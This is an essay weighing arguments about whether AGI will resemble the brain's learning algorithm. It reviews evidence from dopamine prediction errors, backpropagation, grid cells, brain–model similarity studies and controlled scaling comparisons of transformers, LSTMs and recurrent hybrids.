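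The obvious objection to Byrnes is that if the brain's learning algorithm were simple enough to write down, somebody should perhaps have found it by now. Mountcastle published his hypothesis in 1978, and many researchers have since proposed theories of what the cortex computes. None of these theories has led to a system that learns as broadly as a person does, or even to general agreement among neuroscientists.

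This objection is weak for the first few decades, because computers were then too small to test a correct theory properly. Backpropagation was well known by the late 1980s but looked unimpressive on many problems until people ran it on much faster hardware with far more data. The right theory of the cortex might have looked equally unimpressive in 1990.

That answer has become weaker. If the chips of 2022 could already run an AGI, as Byrnes and Cannell believe, anyone who has had the right theory since then could have shown striking results. Neuroscientists may lack the data to choose between theories, as Marblestone believed in 2016. Or the algorithm may have several parts that achieve little until all of them are present. Both explanations are plausible, but either would make the algorithm harder to find than its simplicity suggests.

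Byrnes says that researchers might work out the important algorithms within five years or might need a hundred, and he objects only to those who are certain that it can't happen soon. He calls his belief that people already vaguely understand how the cortex produces intelligence a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He has some reason to think that researchers needn't reproduce every detail. Young children sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and engineers could copy known features such as the layout of the 180 areas without explaining them.

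His comparison with predictions about flight in 1870 helps show what engineers can learn from an example they don't understand. The Wright brothers needed enough lift, enough thrust and a way to keep their balance, and they could work on these without being able to explain how a bird's muscles and feathers work together or how an insect hovers. In 1901 they tested about 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel. They steered their gliders by twisting the wings, partly because they had watched birds do something similar.

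But aviators could measure lift separately, and a wing that produced a little more of it was a clear improvement. Researchers do not yet know how to divide the cortex's work into parts they can test in the same way. The history of flight is also better evidence that engineers can succeed without a complete theory of birds than that their machines will resemble birds. Aeroplanes kept fixed wings but soon replaced wing-twisting with hinged flaps.

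### Connectomes and emulation

Marblestone wrote to Karnofsky in 2016 that there were "exactly zero" detailed wiring maps of the cortex across different areas. Such a map, called a connectome, records the neurons in a piece of tissue and the synapses, or junctions, between them. In April 2025 the MICrONS project, a collaboration of more than 150 researchers, published one for a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The map covers more than 200,000 cells, including about 84,000 neurons, and about 500 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos.

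They found that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect with each other, both within an area and between neighbouring visual areas. The uniformity hypothesis predicts a common wiring rule, but every area in the sample handles vision. A separate team published a map of a similar volume of human temporal cortex in 2024. Differences between the two maps could come from species, region or age, so comparing them can't settle whether the hypothesis is right. A better test would compare visual, motor and frontal cortex in the same animal at the same level of detail.

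Even a perfect connectome would show what a brain had learned more directly than how it learned, because it records which connections exist at one moment, not the rule by which they change. Researchers would have to infer that rule by comparing brains with different experiences or by observing synapses in living animals as they learn.

In 1986 biologists published the connectome, or wiring map, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but no complete simulation yet reproduces the worm's behaviour. The map doesn't record how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron responds to its inputs. In 2024 Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with the measured connections of part of the fruit fly's visual system, then trained the unknown synapse and neuron settings until the network could detect motion. The trained network's activity agreed with experimental results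 from 26 earlier studies.

Byrnes had cited a 2017 map of the fly's motion-detecting circuit as evidence that implementation can be almost impossible to understand, because the map didn't settle which of two theories of the circuit was right. Lappalainen and colleagues made progress on the same circuit by combining its wiring with a guess about its purpose, much as Byrnes recommends. The guess was easy for motion detection, but for most of the cortex, nobody knows what task to train such a network on.

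In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions described a larger simulation, covering an entire mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The Fugaku supercomputer took about half a minute to simulate one second of activity. The team built the model from data about cell types and typical connections rather than a complete wiring map of one animal, so it had none of a real mouse's memories or skills.

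Emulation, which means copying a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, would in principle let people build an AGI without knowing the learning algorithm. Byrnes doubts that it will come first. He suspects that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would miss details that affect a person's character, especially in the brainstem, where evolution may have used cells in odd ways. Someone who wanted only the learning algorithm could ignore most of those details if they knew which ones to ignore.

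## Where brains and AI systems have converged

*My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* gives three examples of methods that AI researchers devised before they were found in the brain: temporal-difference learning, self-supervised learning and feedback control. Byrnes admits that these examples are controversial. If evolution and engineers did find the methods separately, the examples are better evidence for the Unique Solution view than the history of the fast Fourier transform is.

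A brain and an AI system can resemble each other in how they learn, how they are laid out, or what they have learned. The Unique Solution view concerns learning algorithms, so a shared learning rule would be the most direct evidence for it. Shared knowledge is weaker evidence because different ways of learning can produce it, just as two taxi drivers can know the same streets although one studied a map and the other drove around.

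### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

A temporal-difference learner improves its predictions of reward at every step, without waiting for the final result. It gives each situation a value V, its estimate of the reward still to come. On moving from one situation to the next, it calculates an error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is any reward it has just received and γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. It then adds αδ to V(now), where α sets the speed of learning.

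Suppose a monkey hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets one unit of juice. Both values start at 0, γ is 1 and α is 0.5.

| Trial | Error when the light appears | New V(tone) | Error when the juice arrives | New V(light) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

With more trials, both values approach 1. The juice then causes almost no error, and leaving it out causes an error of about −1. The tone still comes without warning, so it raises the prediction from 0 to nearly 1 and causes an error of about +1.

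In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in macaques follow this pattern. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55% to 80% of the neurons in those experiments fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. They fired less when an expected reward did not come, and a fully expected reward did not change their firing. Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. A rat that already knows a light predicts food learns little about a tone added to the light, because it already expects the food. When Steinberg and colleagues activated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats learned about the added cue anyway.

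Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s by extending the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists had devised to explain how animals learn from cues. Sejnowski's *Are brains and AI converging?* also traces the algorithm to research on conditioning. In effect, researchers inferred a rule from the behaviour of animals and then found a matching signal in their brains. The match is impressive evidence about the brain, but AI researchers did not find the rule independently of research on animals.

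An older program is a better example for Byrnes. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a draughts program that adjusted its score for a position towards the score it calculated a few moves later. This is the central idea of temporal-difference learning. Samuel seems to have started from Claude Shannon's work on computer chess rather than from psychology.

### From an average to a range of rewards

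The distributional version of the algorithm more plausibly came from engineering. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind improved a program that played Atari games by having it learn the whole range of likely rewards, whereas earlier programs had learned only the average.

A learner can represent a distribution of rewards with many predictions that respond differently to good and bad surprises. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* gives each simulated neuron one learning rate for positive errors and another for negative ones. If a cue leads to a reward of 1 or 9 with equal probability, the prediction of a neuron with equal rates settles around 5. If the positive rate is three times the negative rate, the prediction settles around 7, where upward and downward updates balance because 3 × (9 − 7) = 7 − 1.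 With the rates reversed, it settles around 3. A reward of 4 then produces a negative error in the neuron predicting 7 and a positive error in the neuron predicting 3.

In 2020 Dabney and colleagues reported such differences between dopamine neurons in recordings from mice. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises the evidence that these neurons switch from negative to positive responses at different reward sizes, and that each neuron's switching point correlates with how heavily it weights good and bad surprises. Researchers could also reconstruct the range of rewards from the neurons' activity. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* extended the finding to single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in decisions.

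The engineers had a working version before anyone looked for it in the brain, so this case is closer to what Byrnes needs. But they were improving an algorithm that already drew heavily on animal psychology. The recordings also don't settle the mechanism, because in the rival model of reward coding, the neurons rescale their responses to reward, which produces the same lopsided errors without separate learning rates.

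### Does the brain really use this rule?

Dopamine neurons that connect to different regions have different activity patterns, and many do not signal prediction errors. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine release in rats rises steadily as they approach a reward they fully expect, which the standard theory doesn't predict. Dudhabhate and Costa note that a small change to how value rises near the goal can account for this. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) object in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* that earlier models gave the brain a ready-made set of timers for every stimulus. They propose a model in which the brain has to learn its representation of time.

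A larger challenge came in February 2026 from *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, by Burke, Taylor and colleagues. They taught mice that a short tone predicted sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and the other about 600. The first group needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, and the second needed only 8.8, so both took around an hour and a half to learn. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern.

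Ordinary temporal-difference learning treats the learning rate, α, as a free parameter, so a modeller could make it ten times larger for the second group, but the theory gives no reason to do so. Burke and colleagues explain their result with a model in which a reward prompts the animal to learn about the events that preceded the reward. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, dopamine in that model signals that one event causes another, and the memory of possible causes fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

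If this model is right, the Unique Solution view loses a supporting example and also faces a counterexample. Temporal-difference learning works well in machines, where it has trained programs to play backgammon at master level, so a brain that learned from reward in some other way would show that the problem has at least two practical solutions. The standard account still has strong support, since Dudhabhate and Costa consider the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. But most of the tasks used in those replications are simple enough for the standard model to solve.

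### Prediction and feedback

A self-supervised learner predicts part of its input from the rest and corrects itself when the real input arrives. It needs no labeled data, so it can train on nearly everything it sees or reads. LLMs learn this way from text. Sejnowski compares them with the cerebellum, which predicts the sensory results of a movement before the movement happens. The corresponding theory of the cortex is predictive coding, which *The Temporal Scaffolding of Sensory Organization* dates to the 1990s. In this theory, higher regions predict the activity of lower ones and learn from the differences between the predicted and actual activity.

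The brain certainly reacts to surprise. In 1980 Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard found a distinctive electrical response to words that don't fit their sentence. It is harder to establish whether the brain predicts the next word as a language model does. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from the brain surface of nine epilepsy patients who were listening to a podcast. They could predict some of the activity before each word from features of the word to come. But neighbouring words are related, so activity caused by one word also contains information about the next. In 2025 Inés Schönmann and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings of the speech itself, even though a recording makes no predictions.

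Feedback control is a clearer case of separate discovery. James Watt fitted steam engines with a governor in 1788, long before physiologists understood how the body regulates itself. The governor compares the engine's speed with a target and adjusts the steam to reduce the difference.

One version of feedback control provably has no alternative. Suppose a room loses 2 kilowatts of heat and its heater supplies 1 kilowatt for every degree of shortfall. The room will settle 2 degrees too cold, because a smaller shortfall would not produce enough heat. To remove the error, the controller has to add up past errors and keep increasing the heat until the total stops growing. In the 1970s Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved, for a broad class of systems, that any controller able to cancel a constant disturbance must contain something equivalent to this running total. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues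 showed that bacteria use such a running total when they swim towards food.

A control problem can have a solution that is unique in a strict sense, and that both evolution and engineers have found. But bacteria use it too, and it does not make them intelligent. The example shows that an AGI might share some components with the brain, but not that its whole learning system would be similar.

### Whether the brain uses backpropagation

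A single dopamine signal that reaches millions of synapses does not identify which of them caused a mistake. Backpropagation solves this problem in artificial networks by calculating how much each connection contributed to the error. In 1989 Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, called backpropagation unrealistic as an account of how the brain learns. It seemed to require backward connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, and neurons have no obvious way to keep the two matched.

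In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that a network could learn even if its backward connections had random, fixed strengths, because the forward connections adapted to them. Two years later, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested this and similar methods on ImageNet, a large photograph-recognition test, and found that the methods did much worse than backpropagation.

Experiments on mice suggest that neurons receive individual corrections of some kind. In a 2023 preprint, Valerio Francioni and colleagues let mice rotate a pattern on a screen with the activity of a few neurons. Some of those neurons moved the pattern towards its target when they became more active, and others moved it away. The signals in the neurons' outer branches differed between the two groups, as a method like backpropagation would require.

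That result doesn't identify the learning method. In 2024 Yuhang Song and colleagues proposed that the brain first settles into the pattern of activity it should have produced, then changes its synapses to fit. In their simulations this worked better than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, such as learning from few examples. Byrnes could say that both methods do the same basic thing because both work out how each connection should change. But as with the Fourier transform, the solution looks unique only when described that broadly.

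### Similar layouts

AI researchers borrowed the most famous layout that AI systems share with brains. Sejnowski notes that the design of convolutional networks, which scan an image for small features and combine them into larger ones, came from research on the visual cortex.

Replay is a better example of independent discovery. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin had learning programs store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, because new experience was hard to get. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together during exploration tended to fire together again during sleep. Lin had a practical reason for his method that didn't depend on research on rats, but reusing past experience is also a fairly obvious idea.

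Transformers came from machine translation research, so any resemblance to the brain would be interesting. In 2021 James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens showed that a transformer with a modified way of representing position is closely related to an existing model of the hippocampus. That model is a theory of the brain and could be wrong. Sejnowski makes a looser comparison. The way a transformer feeds each new word back into its input reminds him of the loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to select actions.

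In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in language models. The term comes from Bernard Baars's global workspace theory of the 1980s, in which specialised processes in the brain compete to place information in a limited shared space where all the others can use it. The inventors of the transformer were not trying to build such a space.

Part of the similarity comes from the design, however, because every layer of a transformer adds its results to a common stream of numbers that all later layers can use. The other part, the selection of a small amount of information for general use, would have to come from training. If training does produce it, the reason may be that the task favours it, or that the models learned it from text written by people who could hold only a few things in mind at once. Studying a model trained on data that no person produced would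 help to separate these explanations.

### Predicting brain activity from a network

To compare representations, researchers often show the same pictures to an animal and a network. They fit a weighted sum of the network's internal signals to each neuron's responses, then test the formula on new pictures. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues did this with macaques and a network optimised to categorise objects. Its top layer predicted about half of the variation in neurons' responses in the inferior temporal cortex, the final stage of the system that recognises objects, after excluding random variation between repeated viewings of the same picture. The team had not used brain data to train the network, and networks that were better at categorising were generally better at predicting neurons' responses.

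In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models predicted brain activity. The best predicted nearly all the explainable variation in one set of brain scans of people reading sentences. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined the datasets and found that some earlier tests had split measurements randomly between fitting and testing, so moments from the same passage appeared in both. Brain activity changes slowly, so nearby moments look alike. When the data were split this way, a simple feature that captured only closeness in time predicted the activity better than the language models did.

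The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* describes another misleading match. A language model trained only on text predicted activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to speech. The match disappeared when the researchers located and disrupted what the model had learned about word length. Long words take longer to say, so word length alone had been enough to produce the match.

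Larger comparisons still find that more capable models tend to resemble the brain more closely. *Alignment between Brains and AI* compared 630 language and vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The correlation between a model's performance and its similarity to the brain was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models, so performance accounts for about 79% of the variation in similarity among the language models but only 28% among the vision models. The correlations don't measure how well any model predicts the brain. At a conference in January 2026, researchers at MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, reported a similar trend when comparing 14 language models with people who had listened to a story.

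A language model's similarity to the brain's language areas rises early in training, along with its command of grammar, then levels off while its other abilities keep improving. Larger models are not reliably more similar once researchers control for the number of signals each model provides. Foom's *Language models resemble more than just language cortex* reports resemblances to other brain regions, so the later improvements may make models more like those regions instead.

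Even genuine matches may reflect the training data more than the algorithm. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 vision models with human brain scans. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity about equally well when other factors were the same, and the training images made the largest difference. The newsletter Import AI describes an experiment in which people looked at photographs and a language model processed only the captions. Scenes with similar captions tended to produce similar activity in higher visual areas. The human visual system and a text-trained transformer learn in very different ways, but both have to represent a beach as more like a harbour than a kitchen.

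### The grid-cell dispute

In 2005 researchers in the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser described neurons in rats that fire when the animal reaches any of a set of evenly spaced points on the floor. The points form a triangular grid, which seems to help the animal keep track of its position. In 2018 a DeepMind team led by Andrea Banino trained a network to work out its position from its speed and direction, and about a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei reported similar patterns that year. The networks seemed to have developed a code like the one in rat brains without being explicitly trained to produce it.

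Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) then trained thousands of networks with different settings. Nearly all of them learned to track position, but few developed grids. Grids appeared when the researchers encoded the correct answers during training to imitate place cells, neurons that fire at one location, and gave each imitation cell a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of suppression. The width of the peak largely determined the spacing of the grid. Real place cells don't have this ring, so the researchers' choices had produced much of the apparent discovery.

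Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory had already explained which settings produce grids, so failures under other settings were no surprise. In 2023 Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others obtained grids of several sizes without place-cell targets, using training goals designed to favour an efficient code for position. Both sides therefore accept that some conditions produce grids, but they disagree about whether anyone would have chosen the original experiments' conditions without already knowing that the networks should produce grids.

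The networks without grids matter most for the Unique Solution view because they also learned to track position. This problem therefore has several workable solutions, at least in a simulation. Grids might still be the best solution if a network also had to save energy or cope with noise, as a brain does. An engineer with different constraints would then have less reason to use them.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

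Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, regardless of their design or whether they learn from images or text. They named the hypothesis after Plato, who compared human experience to seeing the shadows of real things on a cave wall.

Their main test used about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten appeared in both lists. By chance the overlap would be about 1%. The best pairs of models reached roughly 16%, and better language models tended to score higher. According to teaching notes from the Bau Lab, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, a small model called BLOOM matched a vision model least well, and the 65-billion-parameter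 version of LLaMA matched it best.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find a good shared representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. These reasons are plausible, but a score of 16% means that more than eight of every ten neighbours differed between the models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement hidden by noise.

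Later tests gave mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues found a way to translate between the internal codes of different text models without any matched examples, which requires the codes to have a similar overall shape. But all those models had learned from text. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that some common measures of similarity rise because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure between vision and language models disappeared, though the models still placed some of the same items close together.

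If the hypothesis is right, it supports Cannell's expectation that trained models will converge. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's view that they can differ wildly, because he is mainly concerned with their goals. For example, two systems could agree about which animals resemble dogs but have completely different goals for how to treat them.

### Hammond, Byrnes and universality

Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI, brings these findings together in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously* (May 2026) to argue that AI systems might be conscious. He starts with Byrnes's motto that the brain is a machine that runs an algorithm, and Byrnes's theory that most of the brain learns from scratch. Hammond then turns to "universality", the observation that different networks often learn similar representations. He argues that learning is a form of compression, and that only a few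 of the countless ways to compress data work well. Brains and networks that share a bias toward simplicity should therefore arrive at similar solutions.

Hammond acknowledges in a note that some comparisons between brains and AI may be spurious, and says he chose studies that avoid the problem. One of them is Goldstein's podcast experiment, which Schönmann's results have made harder to interpret. Another is TopoLM, a 2025 language model whose units formed clusters like those in the human language system. Its designers had added a training goal that encouraged neighbouring units to behave alike, so the model does not show that clusters would form without it.

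Hammond uses Byrnes's theory but argues for a different kind of convergence. Byrnes expects successful AGI projects to arrive at a similar learning algorithm, while Hammond expects different algorithms to arrive at similar representations and accepts that the brain may not use backpropagation. The stronger Hammond's argument is, the less we can infer from shared features about the algorithm that produced them, and the same is true of Cannell's comparison of artificial networks and the cortex.

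### How independent were the searches?

Deep learning borrowed ideas from neuroscience, so a match between AI systems and the brain is weaker evidence that there is a single best learning algorithm. Suppose ten learning rules would work equally well. Engineers who chose one without any knowledge of the brain would match the brain's rule 10% of the time, so a match would be ten times as likely if only one rule worked. But if there was a 90% chance that they had copied the brain, they would match it 91% of the time even with ten workable rules, and a match would be almost no evidence that only one rule works.

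AI also influences neuroscience, because neuroscientists often look in the brain for algorithms that have already succeeded in AI. They are more likely to publish a match than a failure to find one. A fairer test would be to list successful AI methods, chosen without regard to neuroscience, and count how many have a counterpart in the brain. Byrnes's three examples don't provide such a count.

This objection doesn't defeat his other argument, that brain-like deep learning has done much better than less brain-like approaches, such as programs built from hand-written logical rules. Engineers may have borrowed the idea from the brain, but it still had to outperform other approaches. But some of its success may be due to graphics chips, which happened to suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The features engineers may have borrowed are also so general that deep learning's success is weak evidence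 about which design, if any, an AGI would need.

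## What controlled comparisons of architectures have found

Researchers can test the second premise of the case for brain-like AGI, that there are few practical solutions, by training different architectures on the same data with the same amount of computation. These tests mostly measure text prediction and image recognition, which fall well short of general intelligence, but nobody can yet run the same comparison on AGI.

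### Constants and exponents

Training lowers a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Over a wide range of budgets, the loss roughly follows a formula called a scaling law:

L = E + A/C^α

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A/C^α, is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its overall size, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as C grows.

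A lower constant reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every scale. If two designs both have an exponent of 0.1 but the second has a constant 6.7% lower, the first needs about twice as much computation to match it, since (1/0.933)^10 ≈ 2.

The advantage of a better exponent grows with compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before the transformer. They set the irreducible loss E at 1.9 and fitted a reducible loss of 86.2/C^0.093 for the transformer and 39.7/C^0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM has the lower constant, but its loss falls more slowly as compute increases. These rounded figures give the following comparison.

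| Operations used by the transformer | Its reducible loss | Operations the LSTM needs to match it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.83 | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.19 | 5.4 × 10²² | 540 |

Each hundredfold increase in the transformer's budget multiplies the ratio by about six. The models in the experiment had at most 29 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, so the lower two rows are extrapolations.

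The distinction matters for forecasting. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a design that always needs twice as much computation as another is about six months behind it. But the computation used to train LSTMs would have to grow sevenfold a year for them to keep up with transformers.

### Three older comparisons

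In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that how performance depends on computation in today's AI is irrelevant to the new kind of AI he expects. As evidence that learning methods can differ in this way, he cites a graph from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, which had more text before them.

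The graph supports Byrnes's general point, although it compares models with equal numbers of parameters, not equal computation. Other results in the same paper suggest that many design choices matter little. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected its loss. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48. But by their formula for model size, closing even a 3% gap takes about one and a half times as many parameters.

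Two years later, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained about 100 models of 15 million to 40 billion parameters, using ten architectures. They fitted a line to each architecture's results and used its slope to measure how quickly performance rose with computation. They tested the models on text prediction and, after further training, on language tasks such as answering questions about a passage.

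| Design | Slope for text prediction | Slope for language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal Transformer (reuses its layers) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer (no attention in the part that reads the input) | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Performer (a cheaper approximation to attention) | 0.25 | 0.05 |

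The standard transformer improved fastest as models grew, but it was not the best design at every size. The Evolved Transformer, for example, predicted text slightly better at the smallest size and worse at the largest, so a researcher who tested only small models could have picked the wrong design.

Architectures with the same loss could also perform very differently on language tasks. The second-largest transformer and the largest MLP-Mixer both reached a loss of 1.61, but the transformer scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and the MLP-Mixer scored 58.9. Tay and colleagues point out that these tests generally require a model to relate different parts of its input, which attention is designed to do.

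Poor slopes can also be misleading. The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of a large network. Its slope for text prediction was 0.23, less than half that of the standard transformer, but Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled up the largest version badly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with the amount of compute used. The estimated compute saving is sevenfold at 10²² operations in one study and twentyfold at 10²⁰ in the other. Many leading models now use this design, so the 2022 result was probably due to inexperience with it.

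Image recognition gives the best example of two quite different architectures doing equally well. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and treats them like words. The vision transformer needed only a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, to reach the same performance. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks could not compete at large scale.

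In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues thought the earlier comparisons had used weak convolutional networks. They trained a newer type on about 4 billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips. After further training on ImageNet, their best network classified 90.4% of test images correctly. By their estimate, published vision transformers had reached 90.2% with 120,000 core-hours, 90.3% with 130,000 and 90.45% with 280,000.

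A convolutional network has built-in assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A vision transformer has to learn most of this, and evidently can when trained on billions of images. At this scale, engineers lose little performance by abandoning a layout borrowed from the visual cortex. The result might be different for a learner with much less data.

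### Where the gains in efficiency came from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms made language-model training about 20,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade, and attributed only a factor of about 7 to the transformer. These estimates suggest that many separate improvements mattered, including the choice of architecture.

To find those improvements by experiment, Gundlach and colleagues removed standard components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates, including the one for replacing the LSTM, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the combined changes reduced computation by only a factor of 7.9.

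They then tested whether the gains grew with scale by building a "retro" transformer that used older choices for four components, such as how the network represents word order. Its scaling exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern version. Even if the two curves continue to 10²² operations, the difference is only about a factor of two.

Replacing the LSTM mattered much more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352 at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. The table above would imply a larger figure because it assumes a modern transformer and a good balance between model size and data. Correcting that balance, which in practice meant training smaller models on more text, saved another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted saved a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these savings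 come to a factor of about 3,360, and the change of architecture accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale.

The total is sensitive to small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that researchers have put far less effort into scaling up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. The LSTM's corrections reached back only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer learned from sequences of 128. That is a conventional way to train an LSTM, but it may have put this one at a disadvantage. A large gap between the architectures seems well established, because Kaplan and colleagues also found that LSTMs made poorer use of long passages, but the factor of 352 is much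 less certain.

Better data may have mattered more than any refinement of the transformer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes published from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. They caution that small experiments can't show the benefit of many recipe changes that were meant to keep very large training runs stable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that data quality and a few scale-dependent changes may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress.

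Patel and Han compared recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, all of which used transformers. Their result therefore shows how much engineers gained by refining one architecture, and it doesn't conflict with the much larger gain from replacing the LSTM.

### Bringing recurrence back

Cannell doubted transformers because they lacked recurrence, and engineers have put some of it back, mainly for practical reasons. A transformer's attention mechanism compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also has to keep a record of every earlier token. A recurrent layer instead updates a fixed-size memory as it processes the text.

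Older recurrent networks such as LSTMs had to process tokens one after another during training, which left much of a modern chip idle. Newer ones, including linear-attention layers and state-space models such as Mamba, update their memory by a simpler linear rule, so engineers can train them on many tokens in parallel. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a type called Gated DeltaNet. Its memory takes up about 1 mebibyte per layer, compared with 512 mebibytes for standard attention on a 32,000-token text.

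Attention and recurrence are good at different tasks. Suppose a model reads a list of a thousand telephone numbers and then has to give one of them. A model with attention can look back at the right entry, but a recurrent model has a small fixed memory and may already have lost it. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA trained Mamba models, which are recurrent, and a transformer, which uses attention, on the same data. Each had 8 billion parameters. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tests but did worse at copying and at looking up an entry in a telephone book. A hybrid with both kinds of layer beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

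Recurrence is better for following a long series of changes. For example, a text might describe thousands of swaps among five cups, one of which hides a ball. A recurrent network can update the order of the cups after each swap. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and if a widely believed conjecture in the theory of computation is true, it can't reliably track the order for texts of every length.

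The rule for updating the memory determines whether a linear recurrent layer can do it. In Gated DeltaNet, the memory is a grid of numbers S. Leaving out new information and gradual forgetting, each token multiplies the grid by

I − 2βkkᵀ

where I leaves the grid unchanged, k is a list of numbers computed from the token, and β is a number between 0 and 1. To swap two items, take k = (1, −1)/√2 and let β approach 1. The product kkᵀ has ½ on its diagonal and −½ elsewhere, so the multiplier becomes

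| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

which exchanges the two items. The original version of Gated DeltaNet has β where this one has 2β. With the same k, it can at most replace both items with their average, so it loses track of which was which. Doubling one number therefore makes a new class of problems solvable.

Merrill and colleagues tested this design on a large scale. They replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, with Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. In smaller, more controlled experiments, the two designs had statistically indistinguishable scaling exponents, and the hybrid's advantage came from a better constant.

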